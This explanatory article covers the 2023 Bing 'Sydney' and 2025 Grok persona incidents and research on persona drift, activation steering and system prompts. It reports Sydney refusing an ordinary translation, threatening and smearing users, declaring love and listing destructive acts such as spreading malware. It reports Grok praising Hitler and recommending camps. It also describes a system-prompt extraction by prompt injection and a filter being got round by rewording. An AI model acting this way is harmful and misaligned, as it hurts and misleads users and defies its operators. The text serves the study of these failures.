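# The Bing Sydney and Grok incidents and the laboratory study of AI persona drift

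## Chatbot personas and the terms used to study them

Bing Chat and Grok are chatbots built on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-named Sydney, threatened users and declared love to one of them. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A chatbot's persona is the character it presents in its replies, including its traits, tone and claimed identity. Some researchers who study personas have cited both episodes as reasons for their work. For example, *Persona vectors* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, opens with both and then reports experiments on two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neither model ran Bing Chat or Grok, so it is unclear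 whether the mechanisms in such experiments explain what the two products did or only produce similar behavior.

### How a text predictor comes to play a character

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pre-training, they run an enormous collection of text through a neural network and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, until it predicts the next token well. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this prediction as a conditional probability, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, which gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

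Much of the training text is by or about people, so predicting it well requires some model of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants for himself. A plausible next sentence depends on what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

Shanahan and colleagues describe two additions that turn this predictor into a chatbot. A program interleaves the user's messages with the model's continuations, and the operator puts a hidden description of a helpful assistant before the conversation, usually with some sample dialogue. The most probable continuation is then whatever such an assistant would say next. Marks and colleagues point to a 2021 version of this method that used fourteen sample conversations as its prompt.

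The resulting character is less fixed than it looks. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the conversation so far leaves many characters possible, and each new message rules some out and makes others more likely. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have an object in mind. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates it, the chatbot may name a different object that is equally consistent with every earlier answer, because the model had never selected one.

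Their account mostly concerns models that have only been through pre-training. Commercial developers then adjust the weights further, using conversations between a user and an assistant, in a stage called post-training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) write in *The Assistant Axis* that this stage may include training on curated conversations, training against a written specification, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot's weights to make replies that the second model scores highly more likely. Post-training produces the Assistant persona, a helpful and harmless character that the model presents by default, even without a hidden passage describing it.

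Much of the text predictor remains after post-training. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat, the model produced the metadata of a programming notebook instead of a poem, as though the request were a line in such a file. In another test, they began a reply from Claude Opus 4 with half a sentence about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". This is a stock goal in stories about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged it.

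Where post-training has left the Assistant persona vague, older material can fill it in. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts that the writer nostalgebraist argued this in 2025, describing the assistant as an underspecified fictional character. Lu and colleagues reach a compatible view from measurements inside three open models. They conclude that post-training moves a model towards one region in a space of possible characters but only "loosely tethers" it there.

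Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the character accounts for. One of their results is hard to explain if the character accounts for all of it. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip chooses between a probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water, and they cut the text off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the side that leads to the puzzle 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Over many variants, the pre-trained model beneath it typically gave each side about even odds. The model was completing the user's turn, so post-training had changed more than what the assistant character says.

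### Four places where a chatbot's behaviour can change

A deployed chatbot's weights stay fixed while it composes a reply, but the text that the software feeds in varies, and the program draws tokens at random. For Copilot in Bing, the later name of Bing Chat, Microsoft lists that text as the user's prompt, recent conversation history, the "metaprompt" and the top search results. Metaprompt is Microsoft's word for what most of the field calls a system prompt, the operator's instructions that come before the conversation and that the user usually can't see. Changes in behaviour can therefore come from four places: the weights, the system prompt, the conversation so far, and outside text that the software fetches through a search or copies from a public thread.

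In a hypothetical case, a customer asks the chatbot on a furniture shop's website when her sofa will arrive, and it replies, "It comes when it comes. Stop asking."

The cause may be in the weights. For example, the developer's latest round of post-training may have rewarded short, cutting replies because testers found them funny. The chatbot would then be rude to this customer from its first reply, as would other shops' chatbots that use the same model, until the developer replaced the weights.

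The problem could also come from the system prompt rather than the weights, if the shop's manager has added a line telling the chatbot to be blunt and not coddle people. Every customer of this shop then risks the rude reply until the line is deleted, while customers elsewhere are unaffected.

Perhaps nobody wrote such an instruction, but the customer and the chatbot have been trading insults for forty messages, so another insult is the most likely continuation. If she opens a new chat and asks again, the chatbot gives her a delivery date.

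Alternatively, her question may have triggered a search that returned a forum thread in which people jeer at customers who ask about late sofas, and the model continued in the same tone. In that case, the reply would be polite with search off. The chatbot could also pick up this tone if it were answering under a social media post and the software fed it the jeering comments above.

The customer sees the same seven words each time, so a screenshot can't distinguish the cases. An ablation can help distinguish them by removing one component, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the rudeness goes away. The shop can do this with its own system prompt, but testing the weights this way requires access to earlier versions of them. Even an ablation can mislead if causes combine. If the model is rude only when a blunt instruction meets a jeering thread, removing either one restores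 politeness, and an investigator who tried removing only the instruction would wrongly blame the manager alone.

Developers try to rank these sources of text by authority. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses a framework called the Chain of Command to decide which instructions apply. According to Nathan Lambert's summary of the December 2025 version in *An Introduction to Character Training*, system instructions outrank the developer's, the developer's outrank the user's, and quoted or retrieved text has no authority by default. The framework describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. The model still receives all the text in one context, and it is an empirical question whether it treats a jeering forum thread as information or as an example to follow.

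Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether the way harmful advice is presented changes how a model answers other questions. They took eight pieces of harmful advice, on risky investments or extreme sports, and kept the wording fixed. In one condition the advice appeared as worked examples, each a question followed by a harmful answer, in a pattern left open for the model to continue. In another it appeared as documents to consult. They then asked the model 64 other questions, most of them on different subjects, and counted how often the answers were broadly harmful. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate was 30.0 percentage points higher when the investment advice was framed as worked examples rather than as documents, and 31.6 points higher for the sports advice. As documents, the advice had almost no effect (under 1%). But when the researchers added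 an instruction to continue in the style of the documents, the rate with the investment advice rose from 0% to 68%.

The results differed widely by model. In a further test, the researchers placed the harmful text either in the assistant's own earlier turns or in the output of a software tool, and told the model to continue in the same manner. Gemini did so in both cases, while Grok 4.1 mostly did not when the text was in the tool output. Several other models showed no difference between worked examples and documents. I would not apply these numbers to the Bing Chat of 2023 or the Grok of July 2025, but for those chatbots too, knowing which text entered the input is not enough to tell how that text affected the chatbot.

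### Activations, directions, projection and steering

The ablations above use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers who have the weights can also study its internal computations. As a model processes a token, each layer computes a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, called an activation. One can think of an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

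A direction is a line of travel in that space. To find one for a character trait, researchers usually collect activations from replies that show the trait and from replies that don't, average each group, and subtract:

$$d = \text{mean}(\text{with trait}) - \text{mean}(\text{without trait})$$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the activations averaged (5, 4) for the shop's rude replies and (2, 0) for its polite ones. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives a rudeness direction of (0.6, 0.8). Anthropic uses the term "persona vector" for a direction like this that represents a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy (insincere flattery).

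A projection is a number that measures how far an activation lies along a direction. If the direction has length 1, one multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. If the next reply has the activation (3, 1), its projection on the rudeness direction is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. This figure means little until it is compared with the projection for a typical polite reply or for the same chatbot ten messages earlier.

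Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activation, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write this as replacing $v$ with $v + m \cdot d$, where $v$ is the activation, $d$ is the direction and $m$ sets the strength. In the toy example, steering with $m = 2$ turns (3, 1) into (4.2, 2.6) and raises the projection from 2.6 to 4.6. The weights and the input text don't change. Steering is mostly a laboratory technique, but Anthropic released a steered model, Golden Gate Claude, to the public for a day in 2024. Lambert recalls that it could not stop presenting itself as the bridge.

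Steering can support a stronger claim than projection. A high projection before rude replies shows that the direction is correlated with rudeness. If steering along it makes polite replies rude, the direction can also cause rudeness. Neither result shows what caused the reply about the sofa. Finding that out would require the activations from that conversation, or at least the same weights and input to run again.

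### Shifts from training, from instructions and during a conversation

Persona shifts come in three kinds, and they call for different evidence.

A shift caused by training changes the model's weights, so it appears in new conversations too. Lambert gives the example of GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, which OpenAI updated in April 2025 using thumbs-up ratings from users. The update made the model flatter people and encourage bad ideas. OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed the problem, and the company withdrew the update within days.

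Instructions can shift a model's persona without changing its weights. The shift can appear in the first reply after the operator edits the system prompt or a user asks for a role, and it should disappear when the instruction is removed. Lambert and his co-authors also found that personas written into a system prompt were easier to dislodge than those trained into the weights, which kept showing through after they told the model to drop them.

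Persona drift is movement away from the Assistant persona during use, with the weights unchanged and without anyone asking for the new character. Lu and colleagues use the term roughly this way, for models that slip into harmful or bizarre behaviour uncharacteristic of their usual persona. Other researchers use it for movement away from whatever role the system prompt assigned. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) follows this second usage and cites work from 2024 that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation, perhaps because the system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows. If a model told to play a pirate lapses into polite assistance, it has drifted in the second sense but moved closer to the Assistant persona.

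Drift also need not be slow, though the word suggests it. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the state of a long programming session at twelve points and asked each copy unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. They compared the answers with the same model's answers after filler text of equal length. On a four-point scale of assistant-like manner, from 0 to 3, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the programming session than after the filler. The drop often appeared at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily afterwards.

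Bigelow and colleagues offer a reason why accumulating text might produce a sudden change. They treat the model as weighing a persona $c$ against its absence $c'$, given the text $x$:

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the starting odds, which steering shifts. The second is the evidence from the conversation, which grows with each message that fits the persona. If the odds of the rude persona start at 1 to 1,000 and every insult doubles them, its probability is about 3% after five insults, about 50% after ten and about 97% after fifteen. In real models, each further example counts for somewhat less, so the probability rises more gradually. When the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 scripted exchanges in the voice of a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist, the probability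 of an answer in character followed this S-shaped curve, and steering moved the point where it rose sharply. Predictions from their equation correlated at 0.98 with results they had held back. However, the test answers were all "yes" or "no", and the histories were far more uniform than any real conversation.

Some cases don't fit neatly into one kind. If a user writes "insult me", the words are part of the conversation, but the shift comes from an instruction. Text from a public thread is harder to classify, because a hostile comment may contain an order, set an example of tone, or just be something the chatbot has to answer. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that which of these roles a comment plays could depend on the model.

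## Bing Chat in February 2023: what it said and how it was built

Microsoft presented the new Bing, its search engine with a chatbot added, on 7 February 2023 and gradually gave access to people on a waiting list. Mollman (2023) wrote in Fortune later that month that people were surprised by the chatbot's odd behaviour, though few were surprised that it used OpenAI's technology, since Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in that company.

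Some claims about Bing Chat are easier to check than others. Some are documented in material Microsoft published or in transcripts, screenshots and public posts. Others rest mainly on the word of people at Microsoft or OpenAI. Outsiders inferred the rest, mostly from the chatbot's replies. The replies themselves are fairly well documented, but much of what people believe about the chatbot's training is inferred.

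### The conversations

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, tweeted a copy of the chatbot's hidden rules and then, according to Time magazine, asked the chatbot what it knew about him. It called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", told him "My rules are more important than not harming you" and asked him not to hack it again. The exchange is the first example in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a list that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compiled about a week after the launch.

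Another user on the list asked where the second Avatar film was showing nearby. The film had been in cinemas since December, but the chatbot insisted that it was still 2022 and, according to Ben Thompson's newsletter Stratechery, that the film had not come out yet. In the argument that followed, it suggested that the user's phone might have a virus and added, "You have not been a good user."

In a long exchange with an Associated Press reporter, Bing Chat complained about past news coverage of its mistakes, denied having made them, and grew more hostile as the reporter asked it to explain itself. It then compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. The blogger Zvi quotes the agency's description of the exchange in *AI #1*, a roundup of that week's events.

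The best-known conversation is the one Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, published in the New York Times on 16 February. It lasted two hours and, in Mollman's account, left him "deeply unsettled". The Times printed the full transcript, which makes it better evidence than the AP exchange. According to Zvi's summary, Roose first asked about the chatbot's name, its rules and its feelings about them. He then asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that a person hides. When he asked which destructive acts might satisfy that self, the chatbot wrote a list, but a stock apology then replaced it. Roose asked again, this time hypothetically, and got a list that included deleting Bing's data, spreading malware and manipulating users into illegal acts.

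When Roose pressed further, the chatbot called him pushy and manipulative and asked him to end the conversation. He switched to friendlier questions. When he asked for the names of people who worked on the project, it gave Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee, which look invented. He then told it he was its friend and asked for a secret it had told nobody. After some stalling, it said it was in love with him. He replied that he was married. Fortune (2023) quotes the chatbot as claiming he was "not happily married", and it kept returning to the subject until he stopped.

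Microsoft later blamed long sessions, so the number of turns (a user's message plus the reply) before each outburst matters. So does whether a web search had just added outside text to the model's input. The record on both points is incomplete. The table includes one more case from Hubinger's list, in which a user only wanted a translation.

| Conversation | What the user had asked | Turns before the hostile or defensive reply | Web search first? |
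|---|---|---|---|
| Von Hagen | What the chatbot knew about him | No count given with the quoted replies | Yes, inferred: the reply referred to his tweets |
| The current year | Where a film was showing nearby | No exact count; the insults came after the user disagreed | Probably, inferred: the question calls for a search |
| Associated Press | To explain its complaints about news coverage | No count; the agency calls the conversation long-running | Unknown |
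| Roose | About its rules, its shadow self and destructive acts | Roughly ten questions before it called him pushy, inferred from Zvi's outline; the declaration of love came later | None appears in that outline |
| Translation | To translate a passage | Apparently none: it protested in its reply to the request | Yes, according to the user: it identified where the passage came from |

In the translation case, the chatbot refused, denied being sick or violent and asked why the user was hurting its feelings. The user had already removed any mention of the source from the passage. If that account is right, fetched text could provoke a defensive reply without a long quarrel. Yet Thompson, who was trying to draw out the Sydney character, reported that a search result in the latest reply made the chatbot much more likely to revert to its ordinary Bing manner. Perhaps the content of the results made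 the difference, since a page about Sydney's outbursts offers far more emotional text to continue than a page about film times. Nobody outside Microsoft could test this properly because they could not see or change the complete input.

The conversations were also hard to reproduce. Thompson tried the prompts from several viral stories, got nothing similar, and wondered whether Microsoft was updating the chatbot in the meantime. Microsoft later confirmed that it was making changes daily during the preview. Hubinger said he could not be certain that every example was real, though he included only those with screenshots and thought the repetitive style would be hard for a person to fake. His examples are also the worst that people chose to share, so they don't show how often an ordinary user met hostility.

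Observers disagreed about how much of the chatbot's behavior the users had caused. Zvi thought the shadow-self answers were good responses to the question, since Roose had asked for a dark character. Other people who had used the chatbot pointed out that it was defensive in much the same way with different users, and that similar prodding produced nothing like this in ChatGPT. They thought users could provoke the character but had not created it. Roose's transcript fits either view. The quarrel over the film is harder to blame on the user, who had asked about cinema times.

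### Microsoft's explanation and the turn limits

A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft reviewed the first seven days of testing in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*. It reported that users had given a thumbs-up to 71% of the AI-powered answers. In sessions of "15 or more questions", however, Bing could become repetitive or give replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft explained that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. It added that this behavior took a lot of prompting to produce and that most people would never see it.

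Microsoft did give this explanation, but it is only an insider's statement. The company's post says "we believe" and includes no measurements. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press it was disingenuous to describe the failures as just a matter of tone. He said OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic output and called it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had decided to remove those guardrails.

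Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a longer account from April, describes the system's filters. These included classifiers, separate models that flag harmful text in a user's message or the chatbot's output. When they flagged something, the system could withhold a reply or change the subject. A filter of this kind probably removed Roose's list, though this is an inference. Replacing a message on the screen would not change the character the model was playing, and Roose soon got a similar list by rewording his question.

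Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, described the first cause in more detail on Twitter. He said that in long conversations the system had a "tagging issue" and the model lost track of who had said what. It then continued the pattern of the conversation, so if two parties had been arguing, the most likely next text was more argument. A user could cause this by writing rude or strange messages for several turns, until the model slipped out of its role and predicted the user's next message instead of answering. This account fits the argument about the year better than the declaration of love, which the model correctly addressed to the user.

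On 17 February Microsoft limited each session to 5 turns and each user to 50 turns a day. Parakhin conceded that this was "Not the best way—just the fastest". He explained that his team had only recently discovered the drift in longer sessions because most people used the chat for one to three turns. Detecting when a user changed the subject would have been a more selective remedy, but it required running the model an extra time, and computing capacity was short. He was soon discussing raising the limits to 6 turns a session and 60 a day. In April Microsoft still listed the turn limit as its remedy for what it now called "conversational drift".

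A five-turn limit would have ended Roose's conversation well before the chatbot declared its love, but it would not have prevented a bad reply to a first question. According to Zvi, Microsoft also restricted the chatbot's discussion of itself at about the same time. Because the two restrictions coincided with daily updates, it is hard to tell which change was responsible for any improvement in the chatbot's manner.

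### The code name, the hidden instructions and Prometheus

Microsoft told journalists that Sydney was an "internal code name", according to the encyclopedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)*. Semafor reported that Microsoft had chosen the name several years earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models, so the project that became Bing Chat is older than GPT-4.

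The name "Sydney" leaked when the Twitter user Kevin Liu announced on 8 February that he had extracted the hidden system prompt with a prompt injection, a message written to make the model follow a user's instructions over the operator's. The text he obtained described "Sydney" as the chat mode of Microsoft Bing search, which identified as "Bing Search" and must not disclose its alias. Microsoft has acknowledged the code name, which confirms that part of the leak.

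The rest is less certain, because a model asked for hidden text can make some up. Parakhin objected that the real prompt would contain "few-shots", sample exchanges for the model to imitate, which the published copies lacked. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, noted that some versions mentioned abilities the chatbot could hardly have had. However, a user who repeated the extraction many times kept getting the same rules, and the rules changed when Microsoft updated Bing. Branwen then came to think that the leaks were partly real but incomplete. The same user later extracted a sample conversation with a "Human A", which resembled the few-shots Parakhin had described.

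Doubts about the leaks limit what anyone can conclude from particular lines. Some readers of the leak noticed that the chatbot kept calling its rules "confidential and permanent" even when permanence was beside the point, which suggests that text from the rules carried over into its replies. They also suspected that rules about resisting manipulation had made it aggressive. Testing that would require an ablation, in which those rules are removed and the chatbot's behavior is compared, and no outsider could run one.

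Microsoft called the system behind the chatbot Prometheus. According to Parakhin, it had to understand the search engine's internal syntax and used a cheaper model as often as possible to save capacity. If so, the replies in a single transcript may have come from different models.

The main model was GPT-4, or an early version of it. Microsoft's April account names GPT-4 and describes months of work with it before OpenAI released it publicly in March 2023. Testing began in late summer 2022, when Microsoft and OpenAI staff tried to get harmful output from the model with no added safeguards. Other teams later tested the Bing product. Microsoft also had a program simulate a user in conversations built from templates, and had GPT-4 label the results using guidelines adapted from those of expert linguists. Microsoft says its new measures target jailbreaks, harmful content and claims unsupported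 by the sources. Parakhin said that the team had concentrated on accuracy, security and "RAI" (responsible AI) issues, and that this kind of failure was "a genuine surprise".

### Whether the model had been through RLHF

In February 2023, before Microsoft had confirmed the use of GPT-4, Branwen suggested that Sydney differed from ChatGPT because it was "a GPT-4 model developed in a hurry" that Microsoft had fine-tuned on sample dialogues without RLHF. Zvi reprinted much of the argument.

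Branwen's argument depends on the difference between fine-tuning and RLHF. In fine-tuning of the kind Branwen meant, a developer trains the model to continue example conversations as their authors did. This teaches the model the form of a dialogue, but it can still play all the characters it learned in pre-training, including unpleasant ones. RLHF instead corrects the model's own replies. Without RLHF, Branwen argued, the model would answer normally in a normal conversation but respond to hostility with whatever usually follows it in the training text. Mistakes would also compound, because an odd reply becomes part of the input for the next one, and a model that has only imitated good conversations has had no practice in recovering from its own errors.

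Branwen had three main pieces of evidence. First, Microsoft launched the product about two and a half months after ChatGPT appeared, which he thought was too soon to build an RLHF process from nothing. He allowed that Microsoft might have had closer to six months, because Satya Nadella, its chief executive, had seen the model in the summer of 2022. Second, Sydney repeated itself in a way typical of models without RLHF, and Microsoft mentioned repetition in its own post. Third, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering, had described the work at launch as fine-tuning, simulated conversations and classifiers, and never mentioned RLHF. However, Bird could have left RLHF out of a promotional talk even if Microsoft had used it, and poor fine-tuning data could also produce repetition. Hubinger raised another possibility, that failures of this sort are harder to train out of larger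 models.

Branwen later added a note to his post saying that his theory had been confirmed. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft announced that Bing had been running on it. This confirmed his theory about which model Bing used, but not about how it had been trained.

For the other half, Branwen relied on a June 2023 Wall Street Journal story. According to Warren's summary for The Verge, *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*, OpenAI urged Microsoft to move slowly in putting GPT-4 into Bing. The Journal's sources, people familiar with the matter, said OpenAI had warned that it was risky to release a chatbot built on an unreleased GPT-4 without more training, and that reducing inaccurate or bizarre answers would take time. Microsoft went ahead. Branwen took "more training" to mean RLHF, which is a reasonable guess, but the phrase could mean any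 kind of training, including more RLHF on top of some that OpenAI had already done.

Other evidence suggests that Microsoft did use RLHF. On 1 March 2023 Parakhin said that a new switch between chat modes, including Creative and Precise, involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Some version of Bing Chat had therefore been through RLHF within a month of the launch. Branwen took the remark to mean that the earlier version had not, though Parakhin did not clearly say so. In late 2023 Charles Duhigg reported in the New Yorker that Microsoft had used RLHF on its version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers choosing between pairs of replies. Branwen wrote that he could not reconcile this with his theory. He suspected that Duhigg's sources had confused work done before the launch with work done after it, but conceded that Microsoft might have done RLHF so badly that nobody noticed.

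Bing Chat's use of GPT-4 is documented, but the claim that the February model had not been trained with RLHF is still an inference, though a plausible one. If it is true, Sydney's behaviour is poor evidence about how firmly RLHF keeps a chatbot in its assistant character.

### The trials in India and the safety board

Microsoft had tested the chatbot with the public long before February. Parakhin tweeted that Sydney had been "running in several markets for a year with no one complaining", and when someone asked which markets, he said mostly India and Indonesia.

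Users had complained about the chatbot before its launch. Semafor found posts on a Microsoft forum from the Indian trial, including one in which the chatbot had told a user that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative on the forum seemed not to know which product they meant. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dates this public testing to November 2022. In another exchange from that month, a user said that a rival called Sofia was better than Sydney. After a bad-tempered reply, the user asked to report the misbehaviour to the chatbot's creator. The chatbot called the attempt futile and the user "either desperate or delusional". Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. These public posts document the chatbot's hostility three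 months before the launch.

There is a separate dispute over whether Microsoft had permission to test GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review unreleased models. One report on Altman's 2023 dismissal, summarised by Windows Central, claimed that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before its release and that Altman attended the relevant meeting but did not mention the test. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

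The fullest account of the India release appeared in April 2026, in a New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) covered the investigation on April 6, and Zvi quotes the passage about India in *OpenAI #16*. According to that passage, an employee asked Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board, whether she knew about "the breach" in India as she left a meeting. Altman had just spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, recalled that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

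Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. It also reports that Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but that Microsoft later confirmed they had. It places the confirmation after the New Yorker article appeared, and is the only source here for that timing.

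Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, later described the test under oath. She had joined the company in 2021 and worked on its AGI readiness team, which prepared for very capable AI. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) records that she testified on 7 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), she also said that the model itself posed no huge risk, but that she was concerned about the precedent for more powerful systems.

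The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's change from its original form, so the verdict doesn't settle what happened in India. Testimony from the same week by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, is easy to confuse with Campbell's but concerned a different, new model. Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared it to skip the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

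None of these witnesses connected the unapproved test with the hostile replies on the forum. Parakhin said the chatbot had developed through "gradual iterations", starting with Turing-Megatron, an earlier language model, and ending with OpenAI's best model. The woman it called irrelevant in 2022 may therefore have been talking to GPT-4 or to one of its predecessors. If it was a predecessor, the hostility began before GPT-4 and more likely came from Microsoft's dialogue data or its instructions for Sydney than from anything specific to OpenAI's model.

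## Grok in 2025: what it posted and what xAI found

Grok's outbursts appeared on X (formerly Twitter), where anyone could read them until xAI deleted them, whereas Bing Chat's occurred in private sessions and the public saw only what users chose to share.

When a user tags @grok in a post, often with a question such as "is this real?", the Grok account usually replies in public. The replies are often under 450 characters, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). The model also receives earlier posts in the thread, so its input can include text by strangers who weren't talking to it.

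X also has a Grok tab where users chat with the model privately. Zvi wrote in *No, Grok, No* on 9 July that by all reports only the public account had gone wrong, and xAI later said that no other service using its models was affected. If both products were running the same model, this suggests that the cause was in the @grok set-up. Zvi also warned that a post to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so even a genuine screenshot may not show everything the model received.

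### The "white genocide" replies in May

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about organised killings of white farmers. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. Czopek quotes Grok's reply to a user who wanted to check a pitcher's reported pay. Grok never mentioned baseball, but it kept the tone of a cautious assistant, calling the genocide claim "highly debated" and adding that South African courts had called it "imagined".

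The next day xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company said the change was made at about 3:15 AM Pacific time and directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". It didn't say who had made the change. In a similar incident in February, an xAI employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The engineer Igor Babuschkin said then that xAI had reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out.

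Also in mid-May, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025), an AI news site, reported that xAI had not said whether the unauthorised change was responsible. xAI promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review and to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. As a result, outsiders had a version of the prompt to examine when Grok failed again in July.

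### From the July update to the shutdown

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the weekend the company added two instructions to Grok's published prompt. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and it was not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Most news reports date the change to Sunday 6 July, although an expert quoted by Fortune (2025) put it on Monday.

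Some of Grok's replies were already worrying. Know Your Meme's *MechaHitler (Grok)*, an encyclopedia entry still under review, dates one to 5 July, when a user asked about a post that said films become hard to enjoy "once you know". Grok said this referred to "anti-white stereotypes" and other supposed propaganda in Hollywood. When a user later asked in the thread whether a particular group was behind this, Grok named Jewish executives. Zvi observed that one could still defend these answers, at a stretch, as reports of what critics say. On 8 July, Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* described a turn towards antisemitism over "the last couple days".

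xAI's own account starts later, with a software update on the night of 7 July. The table gives times in Pacific time, converted from Eastern time for the two that come from Czopek.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July, about 11 PM | xAI updates code that feeds the @grok bot | xAI |
| 8 July, morning | Staff notice the replies and begin to investigate | xAI |
| 8 July, about 3 PM | Grok condemns Nazism and calls its earlier posts an error "from an earlier model iteration" | Czopek |
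| 8 July, 3:13 PM | xAI disables @grok on X, about 16 hours after the update | xAI |
| 8 July, about 4 PM | The Grok account announces that xAI is removing posts and has acted to block hate speech | Czopek |

NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok's account seemed to answer only with images for a time on Tuesday afternoon, before it went silent.

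The best-documented series of posts on 8 July began when a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a TikTok screenshot, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Grok gave the name Cindy Steinberg and tagged an X account. A troll account with that name had called children who died in floods at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". NPR found what looked like the same video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods, and the tagged account appeared to have no connection with the woman.

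Grok also commented on the surname, using a phrase from an antisemitic meme about Jewish names. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok replied with stereotypes about Jews. Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network known for extremist content, drew attention to the posts. Under his post, someone asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to "deal with this problem", and Grok named Hitler. When another user asked why, Grok described rounding people up, taking away their rights and putting them in camps, and recommended these measures as effective.

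Neo-Nazi accounts then pushed Grok to recommend a second Holocaust. Antisemitism was only part of the change in Grok's behaviour. Other users got it to write about sexual violence, and it also posted abuse in other languages. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* reports that Turkey banned Grok over insults to President Erdoğan and that Poland complained to the European Commission about remarks on its politicians.

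### Where the name "MechaHitler" came from

MechaHitler is a character in Wolfenstein, a video game in which the player fights Nazis. As far as the surviving posts show, users brought up the name before Grok did. Know Your Meme traces most of Grok's replies using it to a joke posted by an X user on 8 July, who imagined Musk coming out of a drug-induced stupor to find that he had made MechaHitler. Grok answered several people under that post and began using the name for itself.

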